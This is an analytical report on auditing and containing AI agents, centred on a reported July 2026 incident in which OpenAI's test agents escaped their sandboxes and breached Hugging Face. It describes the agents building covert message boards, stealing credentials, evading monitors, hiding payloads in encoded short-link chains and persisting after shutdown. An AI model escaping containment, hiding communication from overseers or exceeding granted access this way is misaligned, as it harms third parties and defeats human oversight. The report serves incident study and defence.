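A rate limit alone can fail to contain slow harm. An agent that damages five records a minute may attract less attention than one that damages 50. If nobody notices the slower agent for ten hours, it will damage 3,000 records, twice as many as in the case with no limits. A total cap prevents this, so the two controls work best together.

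An automatic stop contains a faulty agent sooner. A fixed limit is the safest trigger, because a monitor with the same false-alarm rate as Zhang, Yang and Xu's tuned gate would halt thousands of harmless runs at a large company.

Stopping the main agent may not stop everything it started. Surapani and colleagues list cancelling sub-agents' permissions, stored data and pending calls as an unsolved problem. The log should therefore record which rule triggered the stop and which actions were still in progress, so that someone can check whether a half-finished payment went through. They also recommend suspending an agent's identity instead of deleting it, because deletion can remove records that investigators need.

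A system can require a person's approval before an agent takes an action that can't be undone. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, along with isolation, strict privileges and continuous monitoring.

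Approval works only if the person understands the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that the screen should show the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, rather than just a bare question such as "Allow this action?" It should also let the person narrow or edit the action, as well as accept or refuse it. Too many requests lead people to approve without reading.

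The log should keep the screen as the approver saw it, their answer, and how long they took. Someone who approved 40 requests at one per second probably didn't read them. The log should also tie each approval to the exact action, or an agent could get approval for a payment of £50 and then send £500.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If a company takes one every hour, it can undo an agent's damage by rolling back, but it may lose up to an hour of other people's legitimate work. If a log lists the damaged records, the company can restore only those from the checkpoint and keep everything else. If each log entry also includes the ID of the latest checkpoint, investigators can quickly find the last one taken before the first harmful action.

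A rollback can't undo a sent email or a payment, and it doesn't correct other agents that read the damaged records and acted on them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes rollback much harder than in a single-agent system. If the log recorded reads as well as writes, investigators could list the agents that used the bad data. The log must be kept outside the state that the rollback restores.

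### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Several reviewers can check an agent's work and vote on it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their errors are independent. The majority misses a harmful action if exactly two reviewers miss it or all three do, so the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If the three reviewers always miss the same actions, the majority misses 10%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

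Language models are often closer to the second case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. On a second set of 300 pairs, the vote scored 68.0%, below the models' average of 71%.

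The researchers measured the overlap with the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err together. They estimated how many independent reviewers a panel of n models is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three models had an average ρ of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers. A panel of ten smaller reviewers (five models with two prompts each) had an average ρ of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent reviewers. The equivalent number of reviewers measures how much independent information a panel gives and doesn't predict the accuracy of its vote.

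Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that having the same developer made almost no difference among the leading models. The leading models shared few errors with small open ones, yet adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of the vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

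Other tests of voting found similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

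None of these tests involved approving an agent's actions, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. An operator can measure this overlap by giving the reviewers some actions whose correct verdict is known. The log should keep each reviewer's vote and the evidence it saw, so that investigators can tell whether three approvals came from three separate checks.

Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than adding reviewers. In the billing example, three reviewers who read only the researcher's report would all accept £4.20, but one who opened the carrier's price list could catch the mistake. Zhou and colleagues similarly found in their experiment that sending a second copy of corrupted evidence preserved the error, while fetching the evidence again from its source often corrected it if the new copy arrived intact.

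### On whose behalf an agent acts

Separate identities show which agent acted, but not who asked it to. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

This missing link also makes attacks easier. In the poisoned-proposal case, the reader agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The file host receives a valid request, and nothing in it shows that the employee asked only for a summary.

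Authorization systems can record the chain inside the credential. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without the user's password. Its token exchange extension lets a service swap the credential it received for a new one to use at the next step. The new credential can name both the user and the program acting for them. If an employee, Alice, had started the task, the reader agent's credential would name Alice as the user, the reader agent as the current actor, and the coordinator as an earlier actor. A log that copied these fields would connect the upload to all three.

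The list of earlier actors is weak evidence, though. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access, and agents don't have to sign their own steps. An investigator has to trust that whoever issued the last credential recorded the whole history correctly.

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to improve this, though neither is a standard yet. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) notes that services have no common rules for preserving and checking a chain. It proposes six formats, including some that show a recipient only part of the chain and some that let the recipient verify the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom and each actor's type.

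In other designs, the credential limits what each agent can pass on. A macaroon is a credential to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. The coordinator could add "read this proposal only, for ten minutes" before passing it to the reader agent. If the file service enforced those restrictions, the reader agent couldn't use the credential to open the customer list. In Human Delegation Provenance, another design that Surapani and colleagues describe, each agent signs its own step, and anyone with the right public key can check the whole chain later.

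Most of the evidence for these agent designs comes from prototypes within one organisation. When a task spans several companies, each may be able to check only its own part.

A fully signed chain can prove that Alice's key authorised the coordinator and that the coordinator's key authorised the reader agent, but not that Alice wanted the upload, since she approved a general task and the model chose the steps. Investigators also need her original instruction, or they may blame her for an action she never requested.

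Permission checks can also miss harm that comes from combining permitted actions. Alice's next task might require an agent to read customer records and send an email, each of which is acceptable on its own. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that stops an agent from gathering more information across several tools than its original task requires. If the agent put customer records in the email, it could still pass every permission check, and the company might discover the leak only by reading the log.

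## OpenAI's alerts before and after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's detection had worked at least in part beforehand. Some staff had seen agents breaking their limits in May, and monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued.

### The incident in outline

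OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It was running ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet.

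The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a shared service that supplied packages. Agents discovered that they could leave notes there for one another, and they gradually came to use the service as a message board. They also found ways to make it fetch things from the internet.

From 8 July, agents used that route to look for material related to their tasks. They found login credentials that other people had exposed online and used some to get into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

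### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew of the internet access from late May. More precisely, one team knew, and OpenAI doesn't describe what that team did next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to interfere and not to tell its superiors. He may be right, but the team could instead have passed on a warning that nobody acted on.

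On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have expected an evaluation of hacking skills to produce port sweeps, which would make the alert weak evidence of an escape. The message board was much stronger evidence, because OpenAI hadn't set one up and agents on separate tasks should not have been exchanging notes. The responders already knew about the message board when the staff gave their advice.

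OpenAI seems to have missed a more serious event on the evening of 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. A check of the service's accounts the next day would probably have revealed them. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, nine days after it began, and only because the agents had sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July.

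The response was much stronger this time. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. They also blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI cleared the live service and kept the old storage, which investigators would need to reconstruct the events of May and June.

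OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

The table gives each warning's distance from 11 July, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Warning | Response | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | OpenAI describes none | 46 days before |
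| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep; responders find the message board | The run continues | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Alert after the outage; responders find the administrator-level compromise | Service rebuilt, evaluations restarted on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is safe | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI stops the evaluations that day | 8 days after |

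According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or why it mattered when the service went back online. But one team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June.

Without it, the July compromise must have looked like a software fault, and OpenAI repaired it as one. But the company had trained the research model while the message board and the internet route existed, so clearing the service removed the notes but left the habits the model had learned. On 8 July, agents running this model built a new message board out of folder names.

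Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. Even after OpenAI took the whole service down on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days. Keeping all cyber evaluations off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing would have been much more likely to protect it.

### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI lists no further internal alerts in the eleven and a half days after the agents got back online on 8 July. The first data left Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours into that period, so an alert in the first three days could have prevented the breach.

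The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline lets readers compare the agents' progress that day with the response.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath the sandbox | 3 h 56 min |
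| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

Some of the most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore happened after the alert. Deciding sooner to stop the runs would have helped more that afternoon than a faster monitor.

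The 956 secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that this tool had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but an investigator should still check the tool's later records against another source, in case the credentials allowed someone to interfere with its data.

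### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the company had already gone to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

While following up the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI doesn't name. The account belonged to a user whose login details had leaked. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

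Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

Each match could have another explanation. A different intruder could have found the same leaked login and used the same account. The account's files were publicly accessible, so that intruder could also have taken the Hugging Face credentials from them. These two matches are not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence. The hostname is harder to explain, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve a server inside OpenAI's research environment. Together, the three matches made a common source very likely, and OpenAI reported this to Hugging Face that day.

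Each company had kept its own records, so neither had to trust an agent's report of what it had done. But the companies didn't bring their records together until OpenAI asked for help with something else. If they had compared hostnames and accounts on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already extracted those details from its logs.

### One credential and one service

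The sandboxes were separate, but many used the same Artifactory credential, so agents could read one another's notes without breaking into anything. OpenAI calls this credential a "reader" credential, but agents also used it to write to the message board. Agents that only need to download packages don't need to leave files where other agents can find them.

The shared credential also weakened attribution, as the shared account did in the poisoned-proposal example. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did little good because the agents could still use another shared route. According to Willison, the next message board used a part of Artifactory that required no login, which made activity even harder to attribute.

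Relying on one service made matters worse, because Artifactory held the packages, stored the messages and could reach the internet. An agent could therefore reach everything Artifactory could, however tightly OpenAI controlled the sandbox. Artifactory also kept data between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access.

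Several security specialists blamed this design. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) relays comments they made to the news site TechCrunch. Martin Boone, a security researcher, called the incident a human error and argued that a sandbox of this kind should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called it a huge failure of control. OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's questions, including whether a person or an AI had configured the environment. In its report, OpenAI says that some workloads needed packages or web access, and that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. This explains why a connection existed in May, but it is a weaker defence of the decision to restart on 7 July.

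Containment took much more work than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster of machines and removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, and it had locked away the models. On 29 July, ten days after the first shutdown, it found another version still running. An inventory of every running copy would have made that search much shorter.

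### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

The August report shows that people looked on 27 June and again on 5 July, and found a great deal. Mowshowitz was therefore only partly right in arguing, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* in July, that the model hadn't worked hard to hide its tracks from OpenAI and that OpenAI hadn't looked.

However, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Reuters' sources added that evaluations produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI confirmed part of this in October, when it acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in the July evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The alerts came from ordinary security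 and system monitoring, which can reveal a port sweep or an outage but not what an agent is trying to do.

Employees may have pointed out this gap beforehand. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning is good, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response comes from anonymous employees.

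OpenAI replied in its August report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Hindsight is a fair defence for the first odd note in May but a poor one for 27 June, because by then OpenAI's own responders had identified both the message board and the route through the network.

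Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and notes that the company hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about it. Mowshowitz complains that the report contains no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. This omission is serious because the reasons for the 27 June advice would show whether staff lacked information, lacked the authority to stop a run or judged the risk to be low, and each would need a different remedy. More information may emerge, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

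### A test on recorded runs

OpenAI also tested whether auto-review, a safeguard in its commercial product Codex, would have detected the attack. Auto-review has a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permissions. That model can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI applied auto-review to a set of recorded runs from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

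The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI ran the test itself after the event and describes it as preliminary. It doesn't report the number of runs, the share of actions flagged or the number of false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal because the reviewer would have to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else.

A recorded run also can't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked. OpenAI describes these agents as very persistent. Suppose a reviewer had an independent 80% chance of blocking each dangerous call. An agent that kept trying would, on average, get a call through on the fifth attempt, after four flags. Those flags would be plenty of warning if someone was ready to stop the run.

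In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave the models its commercial instructions and harness and found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its former level. The word "could" suggests that the reduction depends on the setup.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan addresses both monitoring and response. It is adding sensors on the machines that run agents, common monitoring across its research systems, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. It is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

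The most important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but their own findings contradicted that.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July, if OpenAI had classed that alert as urgent. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given evaluation at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers an alert.

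For incidents like those of May and June, OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams take part and who can decide to pause or restart work. If these rules had been in force, senior staff should have learned of the message board before 7 July. Much of this was still in development in August.

OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The monitoring has four layers, each more expensive than the last:

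- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full transcript.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The first layer can miss things, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the layer doesn't flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, training runs of the most capable models go straight to the reviewer.

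OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The developers built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is an easy test of it.

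The 30-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August timeline, in which agents were on the internet 76 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. The 30 hours in the replay may start from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent took over the machine hosting its sandbox and then got online. If so, the figures don't show whether the monitors would have caught the first internet access, almost two days earlier.

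A real incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. In July, agents had been online for more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. But the September incident is a single case, and the monitors caught it. An escape they missed wouldn't appear in OpenAI's figures until someone else found it, as Hugging Face did in July.

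EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. That would close the gap that left the July evaluations without behavioural monitors. The 30-minute rule is harder to check from outside, because it depends on whether staff will stop an expensive run when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

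## How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

OpenAI could consult its own records of the agents' runs, but when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, it had only its own server records and did not know whose agents had broken in. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. A much longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, after OpenAI had identified the agents as its own.

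### How weak signals revealed the intrusion

A large website constantly produces odd but harmless events, such as failed logins and unfamiliar programs. Hugging Face's software picks out anomalies in its security telemetry, the records that servers and networks send to a security team. A language model then separates likely threats from noise. Hugging Face says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. According to SANS, each of the agents' early probes was too weak on its own to trigger escalation.

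Weak signals can add up quickly. Suppose the odds that a given machine is compromised are 1 to 10,000, and a certain kind of odd event is ten times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one. After n independent events of this kind, the odds are

10ⁿ to 10,000.

One event raises the odds of an intrusion only to 1 to 1,000, which is too low to justify waking someone. Four events raise the odds to even, but a faulty software update might cause all four, and then they are little more evidence than one. A model that reads the events in context may detect that an update has just run. Hugging Face's disclosure shows that the method worked once, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how well the method usually works.

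The alert may not have reached anyone in time. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system correlated the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. That account is second-hand, but it fits a fix Hugging Face announced, ensuring that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents began taking data on a Saturday. Hugging Face's notice, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If staff first recognised the intrusion on the Monday, the agents had by then been taking data for about two days.

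### Why commercial models refused the work

During its response, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed traces that could show where the intruder had been, identified exposed credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading models, using their developers' commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A responder who asks what a malicious program does has to send much the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it, so a filter that checks only the text can't easily distinguish the two.

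Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Because the company ran it on its own servers, no provider could block the requests. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials referenced in the log to an outside provider, which would have been a good reason to do it even if the commercial filters had allowed the work.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models had let the company work "without asking anyone's permission", and that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, and attackers can use the same models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, where it said that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and that it was passing its feedback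 to the providers.

Providers could exempt approved security teams from their filters. SANS doesn't consider these exemptions an adequate fallback and recommends having a tested model ready, and Hugging Face gives similar advice. Testing matters because a model that accepts the work may still do it badly. Refusals also do more harm in forensic work than in monitoring. In Zhang, Yang and Xu's tests of log auditing, a provider's refusal could serve as an alarm, but an investigator who already knows about the attack learns almost nothing from one.

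### How 17,613 actions became a timeline

Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox at an outside company and used it as their base. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. According to Hugging Face's explanation, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it matched the logged actions to commands and to answers submitted for the evaluation. It then compared them with its own logs from the machines that process datasets, from its API and from the software container that the agents had entered.

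The agents' logs can show what the agents tried, including attempts that never reached Hugging Face, while Hugging Face's logs can show which attempts arrived and what they did there. The agents' logs are easier to tamper with because the agents had full control of the base and could have edited or deleted files there.

The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Because they start about 26 hours after the agents got back online, their number is best treated as a minimum for the whole campaign.

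Many actions carried payloads (pieces of code or data), which the agents had split into chunks and encrypted. To read a payload, an investigator has to put the chunks in order, find the key and reverse the encoding. Hugging Face deciphered most of the payloads, mainly with GLM-5.2.

It also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. A cluster might contain a failed command and two corrected attempts. Reading every action would take 294 hours at one minute per action. Reading every cluster would still take 105 hours at one minute per cluster, so grouping alone wouldn't have made manual review practical.

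Finally, Hugging Face arranged the activity into nine phases. Its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total of 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
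| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Extracting data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Most of the agents' actions achieved nothing. An extract from the report in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describes the successful route as hidden among thousands of failures, with the agents adding more as the defenders worked.

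The extract also indicates that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days. This agrees with OpenAI's timeline, in which the first data left at about 04:00 UTC on 11 July, 58 hours before the last recovered action. The two companies had already exchanged information, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent investigations would have given.

### Checking the model's work

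The 16 July disclosure doesn't explain how staff checked GLM-5.2's output. That output needed checking because a model reading logs may guess when evidence is missing, as Anthropic's Sonnet did in tests by Yun, Kim and colleagues.

Some of the work is easy to check. If the model uses the wrong key or puts the chunks in the wrong order, the result is usually gibberish instead of a working program. Staff can look up a claimed action in the platform's own logs, and Hugging Face compared the two sources. Staff can also test whether a credential on the model's list existed.

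It is much harder to check whether an action was part of the attack. SANS notes that the events included agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Some of this code was probably written for ExploitGym and never used against Hugging Face. The model would exaggerate the damage if it counted that code as part of the attack, but it could miss a real theft if it dismissed too much as test material. Staff could estimate both errors by classifying a random sample of clusters themselves, without seeing how the model had classified them.

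### What changed between 16 and 27 July

| Question | Account of 16 July | Account of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents? | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Which model did they use? | Unknown | A combination of OpenAI models |
| What were they trying to do? | No stated aim | Steal test solutions, as an inference |
| How did they get in? | Two flaws that let a dataset run code | One flaw that exposed files and secrets, and another that ran code |
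| Which customer content did they access? | Assessment still under way | Five datasets |
| Did they alter public models or datasets? | No evidence of tampering | None affected |

The attack came through machines and services that belonged to other people, so Hugging Face couldn't have identified the operator from its own logs alone.

Hugging Face's early guesses show the limits of its logs. On 16 July it suggested that the agents were using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models with safeguards deliberately switched off. Delangue told Fortune that Hugging Face had probably caught the attack before the "initiating humans" became involved. He was right that nobody was directing the individual steps, but the people who had started the agents were running a test and hadn't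 planned an attack.

The logs also left the number of agents uncertain, because hundreds of agents that share notes can look much like one persistent agent to the victim. The July report describes "the agent" rebuilding its tools each time one of its short-lived environments ended. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, counted about 700 agents in the attack.

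Hugging Face inferred the agents' aim largely from what they looked for. It believed they wanted to cheat and expected to find ExploitGym's solutions on its servers. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's authors, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The inference is sensible, but a human thief who wanted to sell the solutions might have behaved the same way. OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, which was better evidence of their aim.

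Hugging Face also appears to have softened one of its claims after publication. In the extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions "stored in five datasets". The version that Schneier quoted on 3 August describes five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. The firmer version is probably older, because its description of the agents' outside base matches a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, while the passage is worded differently in Schneier's copy. The later wording is better because a dataset's name doesn't prove what it contains.

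### No evidence of access, and evidence of no access

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and that it had "verified clean" its published packages and container images. The second claim is stronger because a company can check a package by comparing it with a trusted copy or rebuilding it from source code, even if no log recorded the change.

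The same method can't show whether someone read a file, because reading doesn't alter it. Only access records can show that, and only if they have good coverage and integrity and someone has searched the right systems and dates.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding of no bulk extraction depends on the logs someone reviewed, so data may still have left by another route.

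As in the Copilot case, a missing entry means less if the log misses more accesses. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks, that the agents read a certain dataset, and let m be the log's miss rate. If investigators find no entry, the probability becomes

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 20%. If the log misses 1% of reads, the probability falls to about 0.25%. If it misses half, the probability falls only to 11%. If it doesn't record reads at all, the probability stays at 20%. In all three cases, the company could truthfully say that it had found no evidence of access.

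By 27 July, Hugging Face had written that the five datasets were the only customer content the agents had accessed, and that the only customer records they had read were operational data about search queries. This was a stronger claim than having found no evidence of other access. Hugging Face had good reason to be more confident, because it had two sets of logs and more time to study them. If each set missed 10% of reads and the gaps were independent, only 1% of reads would be missing from both.

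But the gaps may not have been independent, since agents that deleted traces of their activity could have done so in both places. The agents also gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which may have given them access to some of the logs there. Hugging Face had deciphered most of the payloads, but not all. The word "only" is justified if the platform's logs recorded every read of customer data and the agents couldn't alter them. Otherwise, it would be more accurate to state which systems and dates the investigators had searched and what they had found.

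### Evidence in public repositories and links

The agents left some evidence outside both companies' private logs, in public Hugging Face repositories where they stored tools, command output and stolen files. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, the security company HiddenLayer describes finding two of these repositories during the incident. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. The upload times span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, so the collection can't show how the intrusion began or ended. Within those nine hours, HiddenLayer could reconstruct part of the operation command by command.

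Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, contains a much larger collection. Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov and Will Tom, of the startup Parse, wrote it with five other researchers, using only public information.

The evidence existed because of a limit on the agents' internet access. At first the agents could open web addresses but couldn't submit data to websites. They got around this partly by creating almost a million short links. A link could hold a fragment of a program and the identifier of the next link, so following the chain gave the whole program.

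The researchers came across the links by chance. They had heard that OpenAI's agents might have tried to use Parse in June, so they searched public services that scan web addresses and publish the results. One scan listed about a dozen linked addresses. When decoded together, the addresses formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links contained a reference to OpenAI's internal Artifactory service.

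The researchers then collected links created during the attack and wrote software to follow the chains. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats, some with several layers. Some payloads were encrypted with keys that appeared only in other chains, so the researchers had to decode one chain before they could read another. After two weeks they had more than 80,000 payloads.

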